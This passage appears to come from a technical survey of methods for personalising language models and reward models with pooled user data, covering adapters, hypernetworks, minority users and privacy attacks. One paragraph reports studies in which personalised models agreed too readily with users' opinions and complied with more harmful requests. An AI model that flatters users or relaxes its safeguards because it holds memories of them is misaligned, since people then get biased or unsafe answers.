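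*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) detects collapse by reversing all of a user's choices and running the encoder again. The mean changes from μ to roughly −μ in a working encoder but stays the same in a collapsed one. The paper then adds a term to the training objective that rewards the encoder for producing opposite means for opposite users, and makes other changes to the encoder and reward model. The table shows accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of simulated users.

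| Data | Single reward model | VPL | Kim and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, two types of user | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100.0% |
| UltraFeedback, two types of user | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| UltraFeedback, four types of user | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four types of user, none of the numbers in VPL's code varied noticeably between users, and VPL was as accurate as the single reward model. With two types, 91% of the numbers varied, but VPL was still no more accurate than the single model. A code can therefore differ between users without containing anything useful about their preferences.

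A more direct check is to give the model another user's code and measure how much worse its predictions get. *VISTA* (2026), which infers a person's values from a few survey answers, chooses its settings by this difference. Chen and colleagues found that a user's own code worked better than another user's or the average code, so their encoder captures something specific to that user. The UEM and PERSOMA papers report no such check, but their large gains from longer histories indicate that their encoders use the history.

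### Moving soft prompts to a new base model

Soft prompts work only with the model they were trained for. Another model may use embeddings of a different width, and even if the width is the same, the directions will have different meanings. A text profile can be moved to a new model unchanged. To switch models, a developer who uses an encoder retrains that one network and then recomputes every user's vectors, which requires keeping the users' histories. If the vectors were trained separately for each user, the developer would have to repeat the training for every user.

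Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Start Over*, developed PUMA, a method that needs less computation. They first trained one soft-prompt vector per user on a Llama model with one billion parameters. They froze these vectors and trained a shared network, with 88 million parameters, to convert them into vectors for a Llama model with three billion parameters. They trained the network on how well the larger model predicted users' ratings or clicks, so they did not need examples of correct conversions.

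| Data and measure | Users | Old model | New model, vectors retrained | New model, vectors converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, error in stars (lower is better) | 30,287 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.914 |
| Yelp, error in stars (lower is better) | 32,850 | 1.201 | 1.199 | 1.107 |
| MIND news clicks, AUC averaged over users | 50,000 | 0.531 | 0.529 | 0.655 |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks an article the user clicked above one the user did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The vectors trained separately for each user barely beat guessing on MIND, even though users had 78 records each on average. Zhao and colleagues think the converted vectors did better because the shared network learned a general pattern from many users, which would be another case of borrowing strength. But the network could also have learned facts that apply to everyone, such as which articles are popular, and they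 did not test the network with another user's vector.

The conversion network can be trained on data from only some users. Zhao and colleagues grouped Amazon users with similar vectors, then picked 2,000 people whose ratings ranged from consistent to varied. Training on this sample gave an error of 0.932, still below that of full retraining, and took about half an hour instead of 24 hours. Users could also move through a chain of five models without an overall loss of accuracy. However, every user in these tests already had a trained vector, and Zhao and colleagues leave new users to future work.

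### Vectors that nobody can read

People can't read and correct the 32,768 numbers in a soft prompt as they can a written profile, so the only practical way to find out what the numbers do is to examine the model's responses. In the TL;DR experiment, P-RLHF wrote empty summaries for the three workers who always preferred shorter ones. Li and colleagues had predicted this because an empty summary is the shortest possible. A real person who likes short summaries would not want an empty one, and nobody could have noticed the problem by looking at the embedding.

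Das and colleagues describe the stored matrices in their method as interpretable, but most soft-prompt methods offer no comparable way to inspect what they store. Cao and colleagues recommend letting users inspect, update and delete their representations, which can reveal private behaviour even without the original text. A user's vectors are easy to delete when they are stored separately. To correct a mistake, the user has to supply more feedback and wait for the developer to retrain or recompute the vectors.

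## Adapters built from parts shared between users

A soft prompt takes little storage but changes a model less than LoRA does. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give each user an adapter as powerful as LoRA without estimating all of it from that user's data. One method trains adapters for groups of similar users before training the personal one. Another assembles a new user's adapter from other people's adapters. A third splits the adaptation into a change shared by all users and a smaller personal change. A fourth uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to generate the adapter from the user's history.

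### Group adapters

OPPU goes straight from a model trained on all users to an adapter for one user. In *PROPER*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a stage in between for groups of similar users, since a group has more data than any one of its members. They point out that the average LaMP user supplies about 48,000 tokens, while the data for learning a task exceeds a million, and that the most active tenth of users supply 85% of the data.

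PROPER first trains one LoRA on other users' data and merges it into the model, which gives weights W_p. It then freezes these and trains k group adapters together. For an input x, the corrected layer computes

W_p x + Σᵢ ωᵢ Bᵢ Aᵢ x

where Bᵢ and Aᵢ are the matrices of group adapter i. A small network called a router computes the weights ωᵢ from the text and from a trained vector for each user, so nobody has to sort users into groups by hand. An extra term in the training objective penalises the router for giving different users similar weights, because the group adapters otherwise learn much the same thing. In the last stage, PROPER trains a private LoRA for each test user, and a second router uses that LoRA's output to decide how much of each group adapter to add.

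The table shows accuracy after each stage, for the same 100 very active users that OPPU was tested on.

| Task and measure | OPPU (better of two versions) | PROPER, everybody's data | With group adapters | With private adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification, accuracy | 0.683 | 0.674 | 0.663 | 0.691 |
| Movie tagging, accuracy | 0.613 | 0.593 | 0.701 | 0.747 |
| Product rating, average error in stars (lower is better) | 0.179 | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.178 |
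| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.214 |
| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.490 | 0.488 |
| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-1 | 0.539 | 0.528 | 0.533 | 0.543 |

Group adapters helped a lot on tasks involving films and ratings but hardly at all elsewhere. Even in movie tagging, much of the gain evidently came from the extra shared parameters helping the model with the task itself, rather than from grouping people. When Zhang and colleagues used a router that received only the text, accuracy still rose from 59.3% to 65.9%, more than half of the full gain to 70.1%.

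A second test is more relevant to people with little data. For the 100 least active users, PROPER's average rating error was 0.303 stars, compared with 0.327 for OPPU, and its ROUGE-1 on scholarly titles was 0.522, compared with 0.472. The test covered only those two tasks. PROPER doesn't save storage compared with OPPU, because in the same experiment both need a private adapter of about 5.5 million numbers for each user.

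### Adapters assembled from other people's

Zhaoxuan Tan, who led the work on OPPU, also led two attempts to avoid training an adapter for every user. The first is Per-Pcs, which Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024), in *Personalized Pieces*, describe as a way for users to share parts of their adapters. It works as follows:

1. Sort users into 50 clusters by the content of their histories, and train a private adapter for the most active user in each cluster. These 50 people are the sharers.
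2. Cut each adapter into pieces, one for each weight matrix that it corrects. For each piece, train a gate vector g on the sharer's own history, so that g resembles the inputs on which the piece is useful.
3. Run a new user's history through the model. At each weight matrix, compare the input vectors with every sharer's gate by cosine similarity, and select the pieces that match best.
4. Add the selected pieces together, giving more weight to better matches.

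The system therefore uses the new user's history to select pieces, without training any weights. For each user, it stores only which pieces were selected and the weight given to each, which takes about one thirty-eighth of OPPU's storage.

With no retrieved text in the prompt, Per-Pcs closely matched OPPU on ratings, headlines, titles and tweets, and beat it on citations (59.2% against 56.0%). In movie tagging it reached 41.0%, compared with 34.0% for the unpersonalised model and 46.3% for OPPU. Tan and colleagues found that Per-Pcs did relatively better for people with fewer than 20 past items, although they tested only ten people at each level of activity. On ratings, Per-Pcs cut the average error from 0.645 stars to 0.262, but adding one random history item to the unpersonalised model's prompt achieved most of that gain, cutting the error to 0.336.

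Performance barely changed when sharers contributed only a fifth of their pieces. Tan and colleagues present this as a privacy benefit, though even a few pieces might reveal something about the sharer.

*MTA* merges whole adapters instead of pieces. It also trains an adapter for the most active user in each cluster, then picks the two whose users have histories most like the new user's. It averages these two adapters, weighted by similarity to the new user, merges the result into the model, and trains a private LoRA of rank 4 on top. The merged model is a better starting point for the private LoRA than a model trained on everybody, if at least one of the active users resembles the new user.

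The paper reports that MTA scored best on all five tasks in a test on 100 people with short histories, but some of its leads are tiny. The movie-tagging accuracies are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test had 72 films. MTA would then have tagged 32 correctly, PROPER 31, OPPU 30 and Per-Pcs 26. MTA's lead was clearer on headlines, where its ROUGE-1 was 0.240 and PROPER's was 0.215.

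### A shared shift plus a personal one

In *PerFit*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's hidden states, the vectors passed from one layer to the next, and leave its weights unchanged. To see how information about a person changes these vectors, they first averaged the hidden states for a set of each user's requests, once with and once without relevant personal information in the prompts, and subtracted one average from the other.

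In three LaMP tasks, one to four directions accounted for 80% of the variation, and accounting for 95% took 20 to 203. Nearly all users shifted the same way along one direction and scattered around zero along the others. The 80% includes this common shift, so the differences between people are probably less simple than they appear from that figure.

PerFit imitates this structure with two adjustments of the same form. For a hidden state h with d numbers, each adjustment is

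φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1, where r is much smaller than d. Rh gives the current position of h along these vectors, Wh + b gives the desired position, and Rᵀ turns the difference back into a vector of d numbers. Liu and colleagues train one set of R, W and b on all users' data to learn the common shift. They then freeze this set and train a second one for each user, which is applied to the shifted hidden state.

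The personal set has between about 65,000 and 790,000 numbers, depending on the task, compared with 4.19 million in an OPPU adapter. Among roughly the 100 most active users in each task, PerFit was more accurate than OPPU on films (63.0% against 60.0%) and news categories (81.8% against 81.0%), tied on ratings, and did better on headlines. It was slightly worse on tweets (0.525 against 0.539). A much smaller personal part was therefore enough for people with long histories. But each user's second stage still depends on that user's data alone, and Liu and colleagues' formula includes nothing that pulls the personal shift towards zero when the user has little data.

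### Hypernetworks

A hypernetwork removes the personal training stage altogether. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, call their version Profile-to-PEFT, or P2P. A language model summarises the user's history, and a retriever adds the past items most relevant to the current request. A frozen text model turns this profile into a vector e. For module m in layer l, the hypernetwork f then computes

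(A, B) = f([e, E_m, E_l])

where E_m and E_l are learned vectors that identify the module and the layer. Repeating this for every module produces a complete LoRA adapter.

To train f, Tan and colleagues use it to generate an adapter from the earlier part of a user's history, attach the adapter to the frozen language model, and measure the error on that user's later texts. They adjust f to reduce the error, then repeat the process with other users. As in GPO, training on many people enables the network to adapt to a new person.

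The hypernetwork generated an adapter in 0.57 seconds, while OPPU took about 20 seconds to train one. Training the hypernetwork took seven and a half hours, so it saves time overall only after about 1,450 users.

In tests that used 200 randomly chosen users for most tasks, P2P beat OPPU on five of ten tasks and lost on the other five. It did better on films (44.2% against 39.1%) and tweets, and worse on news categories (71.6% against 78.1%) and ratings. Putting the user's full history in the prompt gave almost the same average accuracy on classification tasks as P2P (57.5% against 58.0%), but took 462 milliseconds per request instead of 40.

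Tan and colleagues also tested people whose profiles differed most from those of the training users. P2P averaged 58.1% classification accuracy for them, compared with 53.2% without personalisation and 52.8% for OPPU. Results for this group improved when the training users were more varied, but not when there were simply more of them.

Two controls leave some doubt about how much P2P learned about each individual. Accuracy for this group fell to 53.5% with shuffled profiles, about the same as without personalisation, but only to 57.0% with what the paper calls a random user profile. If that profile belonged to another person, most of the gain did not depend on whose profile the hypernetwork received.

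### Google's test on small models for phones

A phone that can run a language model usually lacks the memory to fine-tune it, so Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, used servers to train a hypernetwork that a phone could then run. The hypernetwork uses the phone's own language model, with a small extra LoRA attached, to condense examples of the user's writing into one vector. For each A or B matrix in the user's adapter, a small network turns this vector into 16 weights, and the matrix is the weighted sum of 16 learned matrices. Like LoRe's reward model, the hypernetwork represents a person as a mixture of parts learned from other people.

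During training, Augenstein and colleagues split each user's examples into two sets. They generated an adapter from one set and measured its error on the other. They also trained the hypernetwork to imitate a model that had the user's examples in its prompt.

The experiments used two Gemma models, with one and two billion parameters, and adapters of rank 4 and 32. The three tasks were writing Amazon reviews from a product description, star rating and summary; writing Reddit posts from a summary; and writing scholarly titles (LaMP-5). The tests covered 512, 640 and 2,496 people respectively. None of them had contributed to training, and each supplied eight examples.

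The baseline was a single common LoRA trained on data from all the training users. For private fine-tuning, Augenstein and colleagues started from it and trained for two steps on each person's eight examples. The table shows the percentage of people whose average ROUGE-1 was higher than with the common LoRA. A method that made no real difference would still raise the score for about half of them by chance.

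| Task | Model | Private, rank 4 | Hypernetwork, rank 4 | Private, rank 32 | Hypernetwork, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Gemma 3, 1B | 60% | 77% | 56% | 87% |
| Amazon reviews | Gemma 1, 2B | 57% | 70% | 59% | 77% |
| Reddit posts | Gemma 3, 1B | 60% | 79% | 50% | 83% |
| Reddit posts | Gemma 1, 2B | 59% | 76% | 59% | 79% |
| Scholarly titles | Gemma 3, 1B | 50% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
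| Scholarly titles | Gemma 1, 2B | 50% | 55% | 49% | 51% |

On reviews and posts, the hypernetwork helped clearly more people than private fine-tuning did, but the improvements were small. In the set-up with the 60% and 77% figures, the average ROUGE-1 was 33.1 out of 100 with the common LoRA, 33.3 with private fine-tuning and 34.1 with the hypernetwork. On scholarly titles, private fine-tuning did no better than chance, and the hypernetwork did only slightly better. Salemi and Zamani also found almost no benefit from private adapters on this task. A paper's abstract largely determines its title, which leaves little room for personal style.

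Putting the eight examples in the prompt did worse than the hypernetwork in every set-up, even with a LoRA trained to use such examples. Results improved for between 3% and 61% of people. However, both models are very small, and larger ones make better use of examples.

The hypernetwork did use the examples it received. When Augenstein and colleagues gave it another person's examples in the review task, the average score fell to 31.9, below the common LoRA's score, and scores improved for only 26% of people.

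The ranking was different under cross-entropy, which measures how improbable a person's actual text is under the model. In the same set-up, private fine-tuning improved cross-entropy for every user, while the hypernetwork improved it for only 40%. The cause seems to be that the hypernetwork was trained to imitate another model. When Augenstein and colleagues replaced that training with a penalty that encouraged the hypernetwork to combine fewer matrices, cross-entropy improved for 98% of users and ROUGE-1 for 78%.

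Two training steps are also very few. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that so little data puts private fine-tuning at a disadvantage, but consider this amount realistic for phones. They also warn that someone very unlike the training users may need private fine-tuning to benefit much. The results therefore favour hypernetworks for people with about eight examples, but provide little evidence about people with hundreds.

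### How much of an adapter is personal?

All these methods assume that different people's adapters have a lot in common. Sui and colleagues measured this with OPPU adapters on four LaMP tasks. Each correction D = BA changes a layer's output, which has 4,096 dimensions. Using one set of users, they found the 32 output directions that best captured the corrections. They then calculated, for people outside that set,

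coverage = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

where the columns of Q are the 32 directions and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which they call its energy. The 32 shared directions captured between 54% and 68% of the energy in unseen users' adapters. Random directions captured 0.8%, as expected for 32 out of 4,096.

An adapter still needs up to 4,096 numbers for each shared direction to determine which inputs trigger it, so 32 numbers are not enough to describe a person. Most of the shared structure also comes from training on the same kind of text, rather than from patterns in how people differ. In a control experiment, Sui and colleagues mixed up the training examples of many users, divided them among invented users, and trained an adapter for each. Directions from these adapters still captured 38% to 54% of the energy in real people's adapters. Keeping each person's examples together added 14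 to 21 percentage points.

Sui and colleagues built their own method, LINEUP, around this finding. It has 32 shared LoRA corrections of rank 4, trained on many users. A new user's history narrows these down to 4 or 16, depending on the task, and the current request determines how to weight the four that the model uses. LINEUP also shifts some hidden states:

h′ = h + V c_u

V is a shared matrix, and the code c_u has eight numbers. In this form of partial pooling, a shared formula predicts the code from the user's history, and ten training steps then adjust the code to the user's own examples, with a penalty for moving far from the prediction.

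The eight numbers take 16 bytes per user, although the system must also keep the history, or a summary of it, to choose the shared corrections. The shared parts take 151 MB, so LINEUP needs less adapter storage than OPPU once there are at least 17 users.

### The methods on the same users

Sui and colleagues also ran most of these methods, but not PROPER, on the same model, Llama-2-7B, and the same test users, who again had long histories. "Task model" means a model trained on other users' data with no personalisation, and "retrieval" adds one past item to that model's prompt.

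| Method | Films, accuracy | News categories, accuracy | Ratings, average error (lower is better) | Headlines, ROUGE-1 | Titles, ROUGE-1 | Tweets, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task model | 0.470 | 0.783 | 0.221 | 0.186 | 0.477 | 0.520 |
| Retrieval | 0.552 | 0.817 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.504 | 0.561 |
| OPPU | 0.619 | 0.801 | 0.181 | 0.216 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Per-Pcs | 0.503 | – | 0.217 | 0.187 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
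| MTA | 0.526 | – | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.537 | – |
| PerFit | 0.632 | 0.818 | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.524 | 0.526 |
| P2P | 0.521 | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.518 | 0.548 |
| LINEUP | 0.645 | 0.822 | 0.152 | 0.222 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

LINEUP performed best on every task. On films, Per-Pcs and P2P, which do no training on the new user's data, did much worse than OPPU and also worse than retrieving a single item. Some personal training still seems worthwhile for people with long histories.

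In LINEUP, however, the personal training contributes little. Accuracy on films was 63.4% without the eight-number code, 63.9% when the code was predicted from the history, and 64.5% when it was fitted to the user. Letting the weights on the shared corrections depend on the request mattered much more. When they depended only on the history, accuracy without the code fell from 63.4% to 58.5%.

The rankings are uncertain, even though the scores are reported to three decimal places. Each task had about 100 test users, except news categories, which had 49. The rating test had only 112 reviews, and LINEUP's errors on them added up to about 17 stars, compared with about 19 for PerFit. Sui and colleagues tuned LINEUP on other users from the same benchmark and ran the other methods from their released code. The tests used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, so they don't show whether shared adapters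 would still beat retrieval with a much stronger model. A higher ROUGE-1 score for a headline also doesn't show that the journalist would prefer it.

For news categories, Sui and colleagues also shortened the histories while keeping the users and test questions fixed.

| Past articles available | Task model | Retrieval | OPPU | PerFit | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% | 67.9% | 80.6% |
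| 8 | 78.3% | 77.0% | 79.3% | 71.3% | 80.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 78.8% | 79.3% | 72.4% | 81.3% |
| All (220 on average) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 81.8% | 82.2% |

PerFit did much worse than no personalisation until it had a long user history. A shared first stage evidently does not stop the personal stage from overfitting, though gentler training might reduce the harm. LINEUP was the most accurate at every history length, but its accuracy hardly changed between one article and eight. One article cannot reveal much about a journalist, so most of LINEUP's lead over the task model at short histories probably comes from the additional shared corrections and from adjusting them to each request.

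The same pattern appears in headline writing, where OPPU's ROUGE-1 rose from 0.186 to 0.215 with one past headline and reached only 0.216 with the full history. LINEUP's macro-F1 on news categories is clearer evidence of learning about individuals. It rose from 0.560 with one article to 0.585 with eight and 0.621 with the full history.

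## Users whom pooled data serves badly

Pooling reduces average error by assuming that a new user resembles the people whose data trained the shared component. This assumption adds error for users who differ from them, and good average performance can hide that error.

### How borrowing misleads

In the earlier example of preferred answer length, partial pooling gave a user's own five ratings a weight of one third. If that user's taste is three standard deviations from the mean, the estimate will on average fall only a third of the way from the mean to that taste. Its expected squared error is 0.42, about twice the 0.20 expected from using the user's five ratings alone.

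A shared basis cannot represent a taste that had no influence on the contributors' choices, and LoRe is limited further because its weights cannot be negative. Suppose every basis reward scores polite answers above blunt ones because nearly all the contributors liked politeness. Then no weighted average can favour bluntness, however many comparisons a user who likes blunt answers completes. PReF allows negative weights, so it could reverse the taste for politeness.

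Augenstein and colleagues expect both their hypernetwork and examples in the prompt to work poorly for an "iconoclastic" user, one who neither resembles the training users nor falls between them. They recommend training on data from a product's actual users, so that fewer people fall outside the training population.

### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on datasets with different amounts of disagreement between users. The users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM are simulated, while those in TL;DR are the five workers who judged the most summaries.

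| Dataset | Users | Comparisons where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 16% | 33–93% |

P-SOUPS consists of opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. In PersonalLLM, each of the eight users is an existing reward model.

The next table shows average accuracy at the largest training size, which was 100,000 comparisons for PersonalLLM, 35,000 for TL;DR and 50,000 for P-SOUPS. These counts appear to be per user. An individual reward model here is a private adapter, a rank-16 LoRA trained on one user's choices.

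| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Language model with three of the user's past choices in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| One reward model for everybody | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| One reward model, with the user's ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Individual reward models | 86% | 62% | 80% |
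| P-RLHF reward model | 88% | 68% | 86% |

Individual reward models were a strong baseline on the two simulated datasets. P-RLHF, which trains user embeddings and a shared model together, did better on all three datasets, by up to six points. The TL;DR workers mostly agreed with one another, so personalisation helped little.

GPO failed on P-SOUPS, where its accuracy stayed between 49% and 51% however much training data it had. The users had opposing tastes, so the predictor had no shared preference to use as a default. With only six users, it also had few examples of how people differ.

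For new PersonalLLM users, GPO reached 83% with 30 comparisons from each and 85% with 100 or 300. Individual models trained on the full data, which Dong and colleagues treat as the upper bound, also reached 85%. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave only 73–75%, about the same as one model for everybody (74%).

This result is probably weak evidence about people outside the training population, because each new user in Zollo and colleagues' benchmark has only a mix of tastes that others already have.

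### A user who usually disagrees with the majority

The eighth PersonalLLM user agrees with the majority 33% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so this user's taste is closer to the opposite of the majority's. Reversing the predictions of a perfect model of the majority would raise its accuracy for this user from about one third to about two thirds.

| Method | Users 1–7, average | Users 1–7, lowest | User 8 |
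|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 65% | 60% | 40% |
| Language model with three past choices in the prompt | 47% | 33% | 60% |
| One reward model for everybody | 77% | 58% | 35% |
| One reward model, with the user's ID in the prompt | 79% | 69% | 36% |
| VPL | 77% | 58% | 35% |
| GPO | 71% | 46% | 81% |
| Individual reward models | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| P-RLHF reward model | 88% | 83% | 57% |

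The single model predicts user 8's choices about as badly as a perfect model of the majority would. Adding the user's ID barely helps. VPL's accuracy is identical to the single model's for each of the eight users, which suggests that its encoder had collapsed and its output no longer varied with the user.

P-RLHF averages 84% over all eight users, against 81% for the individual models, but it is 14 points worse than they are for user 8. GPO is the best method for user 8 but does worse than guessing for two other users. Only the individual models exceed 70% for every user, but for user 8 they are only four points better than reversing the majority's choices.

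User 8 is a reward model, not a person, and its preferences may differ from the majority's more than most people's do. In TL;DR, the only one of the three datasets with real people, every worker agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time.

### Minorities with little data

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated users who each supplied only 20 training comparisons. Among its 100 PersonalLLM users, the minority was the 15 whose choices the other users shared least. It also simulated 500 users from DSP, a dataset of responses in different styles. An academic style was preferred by 60% of them and a business style by 25%, while three minority groups of 5% each preferred other styles.

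| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everybody | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF, minority data weighted more heavily | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
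| Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

GPO correctly predicted only a third of the minority's choices, compared with 81% of user 8's. The amount of data is a likely reason. The 100 PersonalLLM users supplied 2,000 comparisons in total, which may be enough to learn the majority's taste but not to recognise someone who doesn't share it. Dong and colleagues had thousands from user 8 alone. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different base models.

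The minority specialist is P-RLHF trained further on the minority's data alone. It was much more accurate for the minority but much less accurate for the majority. PAFO is designed to be accurate for both groups. It trains a separate specialist for each group, then trains one model to imitate the right specialist for each user. The developer has to know each user's group during training but not afterwards.

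PAFO does only slightly better than simply giving the minority's data more weight. On PersonalLLM, the difference for the minority is five of 300 test comparisons. The specialist's results are more informative because they show that people with unusual tastes can benefit from pooling their data with one another, although someone whose taste nobody shares has no one to pool with.

### Tests on real people

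Cai and colleagues tested several methods on 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 TL;DR workers, training on half of each group and treating the other half as new users. On PRISM, a single reward model for everybody was right 64.4% of the time. GPO reached 64.2%, VPL 64.3% and LoRe 63.0%, so the test did not reproduce the ten-point lead on PRISM reported in LoRe's own paper. Cai and colleagues' method, MRM, did best at 65.3%.

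Every method's accuracy on PRISM was below 50% for the worst-served tenth of users, and one version of MRM averaged 37.9%. Luck could explain this, because each participant had only about three test conversations. Even if a model were 65% accurate for everybody, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37% with ten test comparisons per person. Accuracy also fell sharply for the worst-served TL;DR workers, but luck is an unlikely explanation there because they had about 1,900 test comparisons each.

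MRM's training gives more weight to users whose choices the model predicts badly. On PRISM, this raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users by less than a point, which is within the variation between runs. Focusing training on only the hardest tenth lowered overall accuracy and helped the worst-served users no more than a broader focus did.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed P-GenRM, sorted PRISM users into groups with similar preferences. The groups had between 18 and 930 comparisons, and accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%. The standard deviation across groups was four points, about what chance alone would produce in groups with 105 comparisons, the median number. Simulations therefore provide good evidence that pooling can serve minorities badly, but the tests on PRISM do not show how many real people it serves badly.

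### Whether a private model would serve them better

Augenstein and colleagues suggest giving people with unusual tastes private models, but they did not test this. They also do not report whether the people whom their hypernetwork failed to help had unusual styles, or whether private fine-tuning helped those people.

Dong and colleagues' results support individual models when tastes conflict sharply and users supply plenty of data. With 1,000 comparisons on P-SOUPS, individual models reached 74% accuracy and P-RLHF only 55%. But the P-SOUPS users are simulated and never contradict themselves. For the real workers in TL;DR, individual models reached 56% with 1,000 comparisons and 62% with 35,000, while an existing reward model reached 65% with no further training.

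Few people will make 1,000 comparisons for a chatbot. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the single PersonalLLM model on 30 to 300 comparisons from each new user, accuracy fell from 74% to 71–73%. In Tan and colleagues' hypernetwork experiments, private adapters also did not help the people least like the training users.

A better shared basis may help people with unusual tastes more than a private model would. Wang and colleagues found that when the better answer was the more humorous one, their ordinary reward model with 20 basis rewards was right only 30% of the time, and 50 examples raised this to 37%. In the version with more distinct basis rewards, the same 50 examples raised accuracy from 30% to 81%. Across all seven criteria tested, even five examples added about 14 points. But humour is a single criterion, and a real person's unusual tastes may be harder to express with the available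 basis.

A developer can detect a badly served user with much less data than a private model needs. Suppose the shared model is right about 75% of a typical user's choices and 35% of user 8's. If the developer collects ten comparisons from each person and flags anyone for whom the model gets four or fewer right, the test will catch about 75% of users like user 8 and wrongly flag about 2% of typical users. If only 2% of people are like user 8, more than half of those flagged will be typical users, so the developer should ask flagged users a few more questions before changing the model they use.

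### The personalisation tax

Personalising a reward model can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model on users' choices and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a model scores a good response above a flawed one. They report losses of up to 20% and call this effect the personalisation tax.

| Reward model | PersonalLLM: safety | PersonalLLM: reasoning | TL;DR: safety | TL;DR: reasoning | P-SOUPS: safety | P-SOUPS: reasoning |
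|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| Individual reward models | 88% | 83% | 93% | 84% | 82% | 77% |
| One model for everybody | 83% | 75% | 87% | 83% | 70% | 58% |
| One model, with the user's ID in the prompt | 83% | 75% | 93% | 83% | 70% | 54% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the tax to individual reward modelling, so it can arise without pooling. In these averages, the individual models lost at most ten points on safety and seven on reasoning. Their largest loss was 20 points, on ordinary chat questions after training on P-SOUPS.

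On the two simulated datasets, both pooled models lost more of their earlier skills than the individual models did. On P-SOUPS they lost 22 points on safety and up to 30 on reasoning, and predicted users' choices no better than guessing. Contradictory choices from different users may have damaged these skills without teaching the models anything useful. A language model tuned with such a reward model could show the same losses in its responses.

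Personalisation can do similar harm even when it leaves the weights unchanged. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 language models with user profiles or retrieved memories in the prompt. The added information made the models agree too readily with users' opinions, narrowed the range of their responses and led them to mention irrelevant personal details. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that chatbots with harmless memories of a user complied with more harmful requests in most categories than the same chatbots without memory. Systems that stored detailed episodes became less safe than one that kept more abstract summaries.

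## What a model trained on pooled data reveals about contributors

In a pooled system, one person's texts and choices shape a component that strangers use. An attacker, meaning anyone who tries to learn about a contributor from the system, might look for four different things:

- Memorised text is wording from the training data that the model reproduces. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-2, given a suitable opening, continued it with a person's name, email address, phone number and postal address.
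- Membership inference establishes whether a given record, such as one email, was in the training data.
- User inference establishes whether any data from a given person was in it. The attacker needs some texts by that person, but not the ones used in training.
- Trait inference establishes what someone is like, such as their age or diet, even if they never stated it.

What an attacker can find depends on which part of the system they can observe.

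| Who | What they can observe | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The operator of the system | Histories, requests and all the weights | Everything users supplied, and the traits it implies |
| Other users of the shared part | Its responses, sometimes with token probabilities | Memorised text and, with probabilities, who or what was in the training data |
| Someone who obtains a user's adapter or embedding | All its numbers, and usually the public base model | Which records are in the user's history, what they are about, and the user's traits |
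| People who deal with a user's personalised assistant | The assistant's choices | The user's traits |

A stranger who establishes that an email helped to train a shared adapter learns that somebody contributed it, but if the adapter is one person's private adapter, the stranger learns that the email is in that person's history. With GPO or a hypernetwork, a new user's examples are only an input, so they do not affect the shared weights unless the operator later trains on them.

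### Whether a person contributed

*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of user inference against large language models. The researchers divided the people in each dataset into contributors, whose texts they used to fine-tune small GPT-Neo models, and non-contributors. They kept 10% of each person's texts out of training for the attack, which measures how much more probable these texts are under the fine-tuned model than under the original. A large increase suggests that the model learned from other texts by the same person.

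The attack's AUC is the probability that a random contributor gets a higher score than a random non-contributor. It was 0.88 on emails from the company Enron, 0.66 on news articles (treating each website as a user) and 0.56 on Reddit comments. Even on the Enron emails, the attack could not identify many contributors with confidence. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-contributors, it detected 27.9% of contributors, and with one that wrongly flagged 1%, it detected 4.4%.

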